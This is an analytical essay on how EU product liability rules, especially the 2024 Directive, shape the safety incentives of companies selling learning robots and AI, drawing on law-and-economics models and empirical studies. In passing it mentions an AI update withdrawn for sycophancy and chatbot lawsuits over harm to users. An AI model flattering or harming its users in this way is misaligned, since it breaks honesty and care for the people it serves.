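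Courts also need less information under strict liability. They have to measure the harm, but in a negligence case they must also decide which precautions were worth taking and whether the company took them. Some precautions are hard for a court to observe, such as reading incident reports closely. Strict liability rewards these anyway, because they reduce the injuries the company must pay for. Under negligence, a company may neglect them, or take excessive precautions elsewhere in case a court makes a mistake.

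The 2024 Directive falls between the last two rows of the table. It imposes strict liability only for defective products, and Wagner argues that the test for a design defect contains most of a negligence analysis, including a comparison of costs and benefits. If a court decided that the monitored robots were as safe as people could expect, the company would owe nothing for the three remaining injuries, just as under negligence.

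Owners can also prevent accidents by cleaning sensors and installing updates. If the company always paid in full, owners would have less financial reason to do this, which is an argument for reducing compensation when the injured person was careless. In Shavell's model, reducing compensation in this way encourages both sides to take care, but it does not limit how often owners use the robot. No liability rule in the model gives both sides the right incentives on care and on use.

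### When only some injuries lead to payment

The table assumes that every victim with a good claim gets paid. Many will not, because they never connect the injury with an update, cannot prove a defect, or find a lawsuit too expensive. If p is the share of injuries that lead to payment, a company under strict liability expects to pay p × €400,000 without monitoring and €150,000 + p × €150,000 with it. Monitoring saves the company money only if p is greater than 0.6.

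At p = 0.5, the company would pay €200,000 without monitoring and €225,000 with it, so it would not monitor. If better access to evidence raised p to 0.7, the company would pay €280,000 without monitoring and €255,000 with it, so it would monitor. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions can therefore affect safety as much as its rules on who is liable.

Under negligence, monitoring saves a manufacturer money once p exceeds 0.375, because a careful company is not liable. But p is likely to be lower under this rule, since victims also have to prove carelessness, and that would weaken the apparent advantage of negligence.

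Presumptions can also be too broad. Suppose courts made the company pay for four other falls a year that its robots did not cause. Monitoring would not prevent those falls, so the extra liability would make nobody safer. It would add €20 a year to the price of each robot and deter some customers who would have been better off buying one.

Raising the damages can also correct for a low p. If half of the victims get paid, doubling each award restores the company's expected bill to €400,000. Shavell considers this a good reason for damages above the victim's loss, particularly against companies that conceal what they did. In *Benavides*, Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. By this reasoning, the total would be right if about 18% of similar injuries led to payment. Juries do not normally calculate punitive damages this way.

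Damages in proportion to probability, one possible form of the Law Commission's risk-sharing proposal, can give a company a reason to take precautions that would prevent fewer than half of the injuries. Suppose another precaution would prevent three of the eight injuries. Each victim would then have only a 37.5% chance of having been hurt because the company skipped it. If victims had to prove that this was more likely than not, all eight would lose, and the company would have no reason to take the precaution. If each victim instead received 37.5% of €50,000, the company would pay €150,000, the cost of the three injuries it could have prevented. This works only if the court can estimate the probabilities accurately.

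### Research a company may prefer not to do

The development-risk defence excuses manufacturers from liability for undiscoverable defects, which gives them less reason to look for those defects. Suppose the company already monitors its robots, and existing methods could not have revealed the cause of two of the three remaining injuries. Research costing €60,000 a year would prevent both, saving €100,000 a year. If the company had to pay for those injuries, it would fund the research. Under the defence it owes nothing for them, so it has no financial reason to fund the research, and society loses a net benefit of €40,000 a year.

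Shavell similarly criticizes rules that excuse freak accidents as unforeseeable. Such rules reduce the incentive to become better informed.

The company could even end up worse off for doing the research. If its engineers found the danger but no affordable fix, it would probably lose the defence for later injuries. It would pay €60,000 for the research and €100,000 in compensation every year, while a competitor that did no research would pay neither. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, likewise concludes that the law weakens manufacturers' incentives to learn more about products already in use.

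The objective standard of knowledge limits this problem, because a company gains nothing by ignoring what others have published. Avoiding research helps a company only when the research would reveal something nobody else is likely to publish. That is a real possibility for learning robots, because the manufacturer may be the only organisation with records from thousands of homes.

National exceptions to the defence help victims in those countries but give a manufacturer that sells across Europe little reason to investigate. In the example, the research pays for itself only if more than 60% of the undiscoverable injuries happen in countries that make the company pay for them. Finland and Luxembourg, which excluded the defence for all products under the old directive, are far too small to reach that share.

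### Side effects of tying liability to control

The 2024 Directive makes manufacturers responsible for changes they control. This encourages them to use that control well but may also encourage them to give it up.

The simplest way to do so is to stop supplying updates. If this freed the company in the example from all liability for later changes, it would save €300,000 a year and leave victims with losses of €400,000. Under the directive, however, the company probably remains liable for its learning software after support ends. Ending support can still protect it from liability for dangers that appear later, such as a new hacking technique, although the Cyber Resilience Act will limit how soon it can end security support.

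While the company can still send updates, the directive gives it a strong reason to do so. Wagner thinks the threat of liability for missing updates amounts to a duty to supply them, even though recital 51 says there is no such duty. But the owner cannot use the directive to demand an update before anyone gets hurt. Consumers need contract law for that, including the EU's 2019 directive on digital content.

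A company could also switch off its robots' learning. If the learning causes injuries and adds little, liability should encourage this. But the company may also switch off learning that prevents accidents. Suppose robots that learn a household's habits injure two people a year but prevent six falls by warning parents when a toddler approaches the stairs. The company pays €100,000 for the injuries but gets no credit for preventing €300,000 of harm, because it would never have been liable for the falls. It will keep the learning only if customers will pay at least €10 more per robot each year for the warnings.

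The directive does not stop a manufacturer from freezing its product in this way. The manufacturer still controls a frozen product because it can send updates, and a robot might be defective because it cannot adapt to a changed home.

Companies may also delay improvements for fear that a new version will look like an admission that the old one was unsafe. The directive reduces this fear by providing that a better version does not by itself prove the earlier one defective. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence similarly prevents claimants from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. Delaying an update needed for safety remains risky in the EU, but companies can postpone other improvements more freely.

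A manufacturer may have a reason to avoid large updates, since a substantial modification starts a new ten-year expiry period under the EU Product Liability Directive. It might avoid restarting the period by splitting one large change into several small ones, but the directive leaves open whether courts should assess those changes together.

Withdrawing a dangerous version can be harder to justify financially than improving a safe one. Ben-Shahar finds that manufacturers tend to leave products on the market longer than is good for society when liability after a recall becomes more severe. Suppose a faulty version has already injured 20 people who do not know the cause. Withdrawing it might lead to €1 million in claims, while leaving it in use for another year would cause three more injuries, costing €150,000 in total. A company concerned only with money might wait and hope that nobody discovers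 the cause. A recall does not create a presumption of defect, but victims can still learn from it whom to sue.

Records create a similar conflict because they help the company find faults and defend itself, but also help victims. Suppose that with full records p is 0.7, so the company monitors its robots at a total cost of €255,000 a year. If keeping fewer records lowered p to 0.4, the company would save money by stopping monitoring and paying €160,000 instead. The directive's presumptions of defect discourage companies from withholding records or leaving out required logging equipment, but they have less effect on a company that lawfully never created the records.

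Under a rule that treats consent as control, a manufacturer can become liable for another company's app by approving it, but not by merely making the connection possible. The manufacturer's safest legal course may therefore be to let other companies connect their products without checking them, even though checking might prevent accidents.

### Dividing liability among several companies

Many AI products combine one company's model with another company's product or service. If only one company is liable, the other has less reason to prevent accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a human supervisor who faces liability for approving an AI agent's last step, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not.

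Splitting liability between two companies can leave each with too little incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose a robot's manufacturer bears 70% of each €50,000 injury and the supplier of its AI model bears 30%. The supplier could prevent one injury a year by spending €20,000, but it would not, because it would save only €15,000. The manufacturer would save €35,000, so it could pay the supplier to take the precaution. If they cannot agree on a contract, negligence may work better than strict liability in Shavell's model, because under negligence a careless company bears the whole loss when the other has been careful.

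The small-firm waiver in Article 12(2) removes even the 30%. A supplier with this waiver has little financial reason to prevent the injury unless victims sue the supplier directly or the contract requires precautions. The manufacturer bears the loss and can bargain for those precautions when it agrees to the waiver.

Making the model's supplier liable may not make the model safer. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability directly increases spending on safety but also reduces profits, which leaves less money to spend. Which effect is larger depends on the costs that accidents create. In one version, the supplier recovers the whole cost of liability by charging its customers higher access fees, and safety investment stays the same.

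*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing liability according to whether companies deploy a system once or continually update it, and whether its data went wrong because of outside changes or because people manipulated the system or neglected the data.

| Why the data went wrong | System deployed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
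| Outside changes, such as a country's new licence-plate design | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Conduct of the people involved, such as users who try to manipulate the system | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads licence plates at a car park. The developer should update it when a country changes its plates, and the car park should guard against drivers with fake ones. For a chatbot that learns from its users, they want both companies to pay for manipulation, because correcting it may require both to act. They also want to stop developers from passing this responsibility to customers by contract.

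The proposal puts pressure on the companies that can address each problem. It also avoids placing the whole burden on developers, which Kretschmer and colleagues fear would favour large companies. However, a court would have to establish why the data went wrong before deciding who was liable, which may be impossible when a robot has spent two years learning in one home. The proposal also works badly for household products, where the deployer may be a family. The directive's focus on control is easier for victims, since they can sue the manufacturer without having to distinguish bad training data from manipulation.

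### Companies too small to pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that a faulty update injures 100 people, causing €5 million of harm. Releasing updates to a few robots first would cost €50,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent an average of €150,000 of harm a year, so the company should do it.

A start-up with assets of €500,000 can lose no more than that, so reducing the risk by three percentage points saves it only €15,000 on average. This is less than the cautious approach costs, so the start-up will release every update to all its robots at once. Under strict liability, a company needs assets of about €1.67 million before the cautious approach saves it money.

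Under negligence, caution becomes worthwhile at a lower threshold, €1.25 million. A company that releases updates cautiously would owe nothing even if an accident happened, so caution removes the whole 4% risk of liability. For a company with €1.5 million, negligence would therefore lead to safer releases than strict liability, contrary to the usual assumption that stricter liability always makes companies more careful.

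Companies that cannot pay full damages also have little reason to buy enough insurance. If the start-up bought €5 million of cover, most of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Compulsory insurance would solve this if insurers could see how the company releases updates and charge it less for being careful. If they could not, the start-up would have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for any accident.

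*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers when insurers can act as private regulators of advanced AI. Insurers mainly influence the harms for which their customers are liable, so wider liability gives them more to supervise. The article also argues that liability without fault generally supports this role, because insurers can then concentrate on the risk of an accident without having to predict whether a court will find their customer careless.

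Another solution is to make a larger company liable for the small one's product. The directive does this when a manufacturer builds a start-up's model into its own robot. The manufacturer has enough to lose that it will want to test the model and insist on cautious releases. This does not help when the start-up sells directly to the public. The compensation funds that Article 8(5) permits would help the start-up's victims, but they would make the start-up more careful only if its contributions depended on how risky its product was.

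A tax equal to the expected harm could work where liability fails. The start-up would owe €200,000 a year if it released updates to every robot at once and €50,000 if it released them cautiously. It could afford either amount, and the €150,000 tax saving would exceed the €50,000 cost of caution. But the government would have to estimate the chance of a faulty update before anything had gone wrong.

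### Regulation instead of liability, or beside it

A government could require companies to monitor their robots. In the fleet example, an enforced rule would cut injuries from eight to three whatever the value of p, even if few victims sued or the company had no money to pay them.

The regulator also needs to know whether monitoring is worth its cost. Monitoring prevents €250,000 of harm a year, so if it cost €300,000 instead of €150,000, a rule requiring it would waste money. A company under strict liability would compare the two figures itself. Shavell considers this an important advantage of strict liability, because companies usually know more than the government about what precautions cost. The advantage is larger for products that change every month, since a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect.

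For similar reasons, Kretschmer and colleagues would make liability the main way to regulate AI. They criticised the draft AI Act for requiring training data to be complete and free of errors, since even good data goes out of date. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". They would replace the Act's complex rules for high-risk systems with a joint obligation on developers and deployers to correct unlawful results quickly, though they accept that society might still ban some systems.

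Their argument is weakest where harm is hard to trace or too large for anyone to pay for. If a chatbot update slightly worsens the mental health of many thousands of users, few will know that it affected them. A regulator with access to data on all users could detect the change. Waiting for lawsuits also makes little sense when the first accident could be a catastrophe, because the company responsible may not survive to pay compensation. Tran argues that regulation alone is not enough either, because adaptive systems can cause harm that nobody predicted when the rules were written, and victims still need a way to obtain compensation.

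The cost of lawsuits matters too. Shavell cites estimates, mostly from the 1980s, that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, compensating the three people whom the monitored robots still injure would add at least €150,000 a year in administrative costs. But those costs arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones.

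Combining strict liability with a legal requirement to monitor can correct some of the weaknesses of each. Suppose the law requires monitoring and half of the victims obtain compensation (p = 0.5). Strict liability alone would not lead the company to monitor, but the legal requirement would. The company would then pay for half of the remaining harm under strict liability, which would add €7.50 a year to the price of each robot and give the company some reason to do better than the law requires.

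The EU has chosen this combination. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and under the 2024 Directive, a product that breaks a relevant safety rule is presumed defective. Complying with the rules is a defence only if a legal requirement was "precisely the reason" for the defect (recital 49). The AI Act will not require providers to monitor household robots that fall outside the high-risk category, so the incentive to monitor those products depends more on liability.

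## What studies show about liability, safety and innovation

Whether the EU's combination of liability and regulation makes products safer depends on how companies and users respond to it. Researchers have measured responses to American liability rules for aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices. None of these studies covered a product that learns after sale or receives updates over the internet, so their results apply only partly to AI.

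### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

In the early 1990s, people could sue American manufacturers over crashes of small planes built as long ago as the 1930s. By then Cessna had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

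*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses the Act to test whether owners take more care when they can no longer sue. This is usually hard to measure, because a change in liability also affects how manufacturers design their products. But a manufacturer can do little about a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots.

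The researchers drew a sample of 20,000 from the more than 210,000 small planes registered between 1982 and 2003, and compared accidents among older and younger planes before and after the Act. They allowed for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. Once owners lost the right to sue, the chance of an accident fell by 11%, from about 7.4 to 6.6 a year for every 1,000 planes. Other ways of modelling how planes age gave falls of 10% to 19%. A separate comparison of planes that turned 18 after 1994 gave almost the same result, and no fall appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987. The published version of the article put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

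Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Other precautions were harder to measure because the records covered only planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, which should affect careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots who could no longer sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

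The results on serious accidents are less certain. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell. The estimated drop would have left almost none, which Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought was too large an effect. This casts doubt on their estimate that the Act saved 58 lives a year, because they assumed that deaths fell in line with accidents. Tabarrok reported that in the published version, serious accidents without a mechanical failure fell too.

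The study does not show that ending liability for old AI products would make them safer. It relies on the manufacturers being unable to change the planes, whereas a robot's manufacturer can still change the robot. If owners who could no longer sue took enough extra care to cut accidents by 11%, but the manufacturer stopped correcting faults and this raised accidents by 20%, there would be about 7% more accidents overall.

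Owners of household robots can also take fewer precautions than pilots can. They can clean sensors, install updates and keep the robot away from stairs, but they cannot inspect what it has learned, and a toddler cannot take more care. Helland and Tabarrok warned against generalising from aviation because it is heavily regulated and buyers have a great deal of safety information. Their study is more relevant to owners who ignore updates. It suggests that owners take more care when they stand to lose compensation, which supports reducing awards to careless owners.

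Liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributed a 90% fall in sales of new small planes to the increase. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates, so liability was probably not the only reason sales fell.

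Ageing matters less for software, because an update can reach a robot sold years ago. The homebuilt planes are a closer parallel, because if liability made commercial AI products much more expensive, some people might download a free model and run it with no one to monitor or correct it.

### Whether liability adds anything to market pressure and regulation

Polinsky and Shavell make the best-known case against product liability in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argue that companies already have reason to make widely sold products safe, because customers avoid products known to be dangerous and regulators set safety rules. Liability's safety benefit is therefore only the safety it adds beyond this. Many victims also have insurance already, so liability provides only part of their compensation. They weigh these limited benefits against the high cost of lawsuits.

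Most of the evidence comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when American product lawsuits multiplied. Small-aircraft manufacturers' spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate did not fall any faster than before. John Graham's statistical study found that liability had essentially no effect on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine did not change.

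These comparisons over time are weaker than Helland and Tabarrok's method, because nobody knows what would have happened without the extra lawsuits. Aircraft accidents may have fallen more slowly because manufacturers had already made the easiest improvements. A vaccine that stayed the same is also poor evidence about deterrence unless a safer one was available. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is limited and open to criticism.

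Graham's case studies show how hard it is to separate the effects of liability from those of market pressure. After publicity about fuel tank explosions in the Ford Pinto, Ford changed the tank's design, and regulators introduced stricter standards. Graham concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the safety improvements he examined, but he thought it might have hastened some of them, especially since lawsuits create bad publicity. If so, some of the apparent market pressure came from liability.

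Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that Polinsky and Shavell's evidence was far too thin to justify removing a body of law. They pointed out that the argument would also rule out ordinary negligence claims against makers of widely sold products, although Polinsky and Shavell had not assessed how well those claims deter carelessness. This gap is serious because studies of the 1970s and 1980s compare a lot of liability with somewhat less, so they cannot establish what manufacturers would do if they faced none.

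Goldberg and Zipursky also objected on principle, arguing that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable, whatever the effect on accident rates. Polinsky and Shavell had left fairness out of their calculation, as economists usually do. The two sides disagree less about the law's faults than their papers' titles suggest. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, and Polinsky and Shavell did not call for immediate changes to the law.

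Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd go further than Polinsky and Shavell in a study that Viscusi describes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* They linked several American limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road deaths. But the deaths, and some of the limits, were not specific to products, so the result is weak evidence about any particular kind of product.

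For AI, the argument depends on how strong market pressure and regulation are. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, before any lawsuit over it, which supports Polinsky and Shavell's argument. But the users who tried that version before release had liked it, so customers' preferences can also reward unsafe behaviour. Market pressure and regulation may both be weak for a household robot, because buyers cannot judge its future behaviour and the AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover it.

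Polinsky and Shavell also consider liability more useful when the victim is not a customer, because the company does not lose that person's business. Their argument against liability is therefore weaker when a robot knocks a visitor down the stairs than when it injures its owner.

### Liability costs and research spending

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability can discourage companies from developing new products, as critics often argue, but that the effect depends on how high the costs are. They studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s and compared what each spent on liability insurance with its research spending as a share of sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent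 4.6%. At very high costs, liability reduced research spending.

The extra money went more into developing products than improving manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore thought this fitted the growing importance of design defects in American law, since a company can reduce its liability for them by designing safer products.

But the study compares different companies over the same period, so it cannot easily separate cause from effect. Companies that invent more may attract more lawsuits, which would produce the same pattern even if liability did not encourage research. This is plausible because Viscusi later found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales, though he accepted that "sorting out causality remains difficult". More research also does not necessarily make products safer.

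For AI companies, the main uncertainty is whether their level of liability encourages or discourages research. It probably encourages research by a manufacturer that occasionally has to pay for a broken wrist. It may discourage research by a start-up that could owe €5 million after one faulty update, unless the start-up expects to go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid.

### When suppliers left the implant market

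The best evidence that liability can hold back innovation concerns companies that supplied materials for medical implants. In the 1980s an American company, Vitek, made a popular jaw implant using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

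DuPont, Dow Chemical and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because these had separate safety problems. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own research into polymers did not noticeably fall.

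In 1998, Congress passed a law specifically to protect material suppliers, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract any benefit from safer products or fewer failed implants, so it is not an estimate of net harm. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but regulators' approvals of new implants fell too.

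Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where a few large suppliers serve many small manufacturers. The 2024 Directive exposes suppliers to large claims. Suppose a developer earns €5 a year from each of 10,000 robots that use its AI model. A single €60,000 claim for an injury caused by a defect in the model would exceed the €50,000 the developer earns from those robots in a year. If the manufacturer were insolvent, the developer would bear the whole loss. The directive's waiver for small suppliers would not help the large suppliers that Galasso and Luo describe.

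DuPont's experience also suggests that a good legal defence may not be enough to keep suppliers in a market. American law already protected suppliers of sound components, and DuPont left even though courts upheld that protection. Under the directive, too, a supplier may have to prove its defence in court. Lawsuits usually cost less in Europe than in the United States, so this is less of a deterrent there.

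AI suppliers may be less likely to leave. A model is usually worth much more to a robot maker than five cents of polymer was to an implant maker, so the supplier can charge for the risk. It can also refuse dangerous uses, watch how customers use a model on its servers and correct faults, none of which DuPont could do with material it had already sold. But a supplier that does leave can cut off a hosted model overnight, whereas implant makers could stockpile polymer.

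### How companies behave during lawsuits

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied companies sued over their own products, using records of large groups of lawsuits and applications to market new products by 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. While lawsuits over a type of device were active, which averaged about seven years, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Their competitors also became less likely to apply, but by a smaller amount. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and it disappeared soon after the lawsuits ended. The companies did not file fewer patents.

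Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. The lawsuits therefore seem to have delayed new products but made them safer. Companies may have delayed new designs because lawyers could use them as evidence that the old ones were defective.

A seven-year delay would be much more serious for a robot that needs a safety correction every few weeks. But such a delay is also less likely, because a new device needs a regulator's permission and a software correction often does not. The 2024 Directive also gives companies reasons to keep updating their products.

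Evidence about AI companies is still anecdotal. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. That October, a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Before that announcement, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into both companies' chatbots. Like Ford with the Pinto, both companies faced pressure from lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators, and nobody can tell from these cases how much each contributed to the changes.

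### Claims and costs in Europe

European evidence is much thinner, partly because there have been so few claims. A study for the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year across the EU. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that Americans filed almost 79,000 product liability cases in 2006. The European figure leaves out many settlements and unpublished cases, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

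In about half of the unsuccessful European claims, the claimant had failed to prove the defect or its link to the damage. The evaluation found the 1985 Directive broadly adequate, but unclear about software and other digital products. In its 2022 impact assessment for the new directive, the Commission expected that making claims easier would raise companies' insurance costs only modestly, but nobody could check this until the new rules applied. The American exclusions for generative AI show that some insurers would rather avoid the risk than price it, but not how often AI products injure people.

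The 1985 Directive led to so few claims, about 47 a year, that it may have had little effect on how European manufacturers behaved. Even if claims rose tenfold to 470, European companies would still face far fewer than American companies did in any of these studies, so the American results are a poor guide to what a moderate increase in European liability would do. Having so few claims makes suppliers less likely to leave the market in large numbers, but it also limits how much safer the new directive can make products.

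### Why remote repair changes the results

After an aircraft manufacturer has sold its planes, correcting a fault means paying a mechanic to work on each one. Correcting a faulty implant is harder still, because replacing it requires surgery. If repairing a robot took an €80 visit, repairing 10,000 of them would cost €800,000, and a company might rationally prefer to pay for a few injuries. If the fault could be corrected in software, the correction might cost €50,000 to develop and test and almost nothing more to send to every robot, so the company would prefer to prevent the injuries.

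Manufacturers of connected products can also learn about dangers sooner. Aircraft makers relied largely on crash investigations, whereas a robot's manufacturer can receive data from the robot when it nearly hits someone.

For both reasons, liability after sale could improve the safety of AI products more than it improved that of aircraft. The studies that found no effect covered products whose makers could do little after selling them. The prediction about AI is an inference from how the products work, and no study has tested it.

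### How to test the 2024 Directive

The directive's starting date, 9 December 2026, offers a chance to study whether it makes companies more careful. But comparing robots sold just before that date with robots of the same model sold just after would probably not reveal an effect, because a company normally sends the same update to both groups. If the directive made the company more careful, the older robots would benefit too.

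A better comparison is between companies that sell in the EU and similar companies that sell only elsewhere. Researchers could collect the following for several years before and after the starting date:

- how long each company promises to supply updates, and how long it actually does;
- how many days pass between the first public report of a dangerous fault and its correction;
- whether the company releases updates to a few units first;
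- whether it limits or switches off continuous learning.

Suppose the typical time to correct a fault fell from 40 days to 25 among companies that sell in the EU, and from 38 to 33 among the others. The first group improved by 15 days, but it would probably have improved by five without the directive, so the directive's estimated effect is ten days. Researchers could then repeat the calculation with a false starting date, as Helland and Tabarrok did. If a false date such as 2023 produced a similar effect, the directive would probably not be the cause.

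Companies may have started preparing when the Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, so the records should begin before then. Old release notes and archived support pages go back that far for phones, cars and vacuum cleaners, but few household robots that learn were on sale at the time. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties and the AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems both begin in December 2027, so researchers have only about a year to observe the directive's effects before those duties apply. Products that neither act covers would allow a longer comparison.

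Injuries are harder to measure than companies' conduct, and a change in conduct would not prove that fewer people get hurt. If 10,000 robots cause an average of eight injuries a year, chance alone will produce five or fewer in about one year out of five, so a fall from eight to five would be weak evidence of better safety. With 100,000 robots, a fall from 80 to 50 would almost certainly reflect a real change. Few companies will have that many learning robots in use soon, so researchers would need to combine injury records from several companies and know which software version each robot was running.
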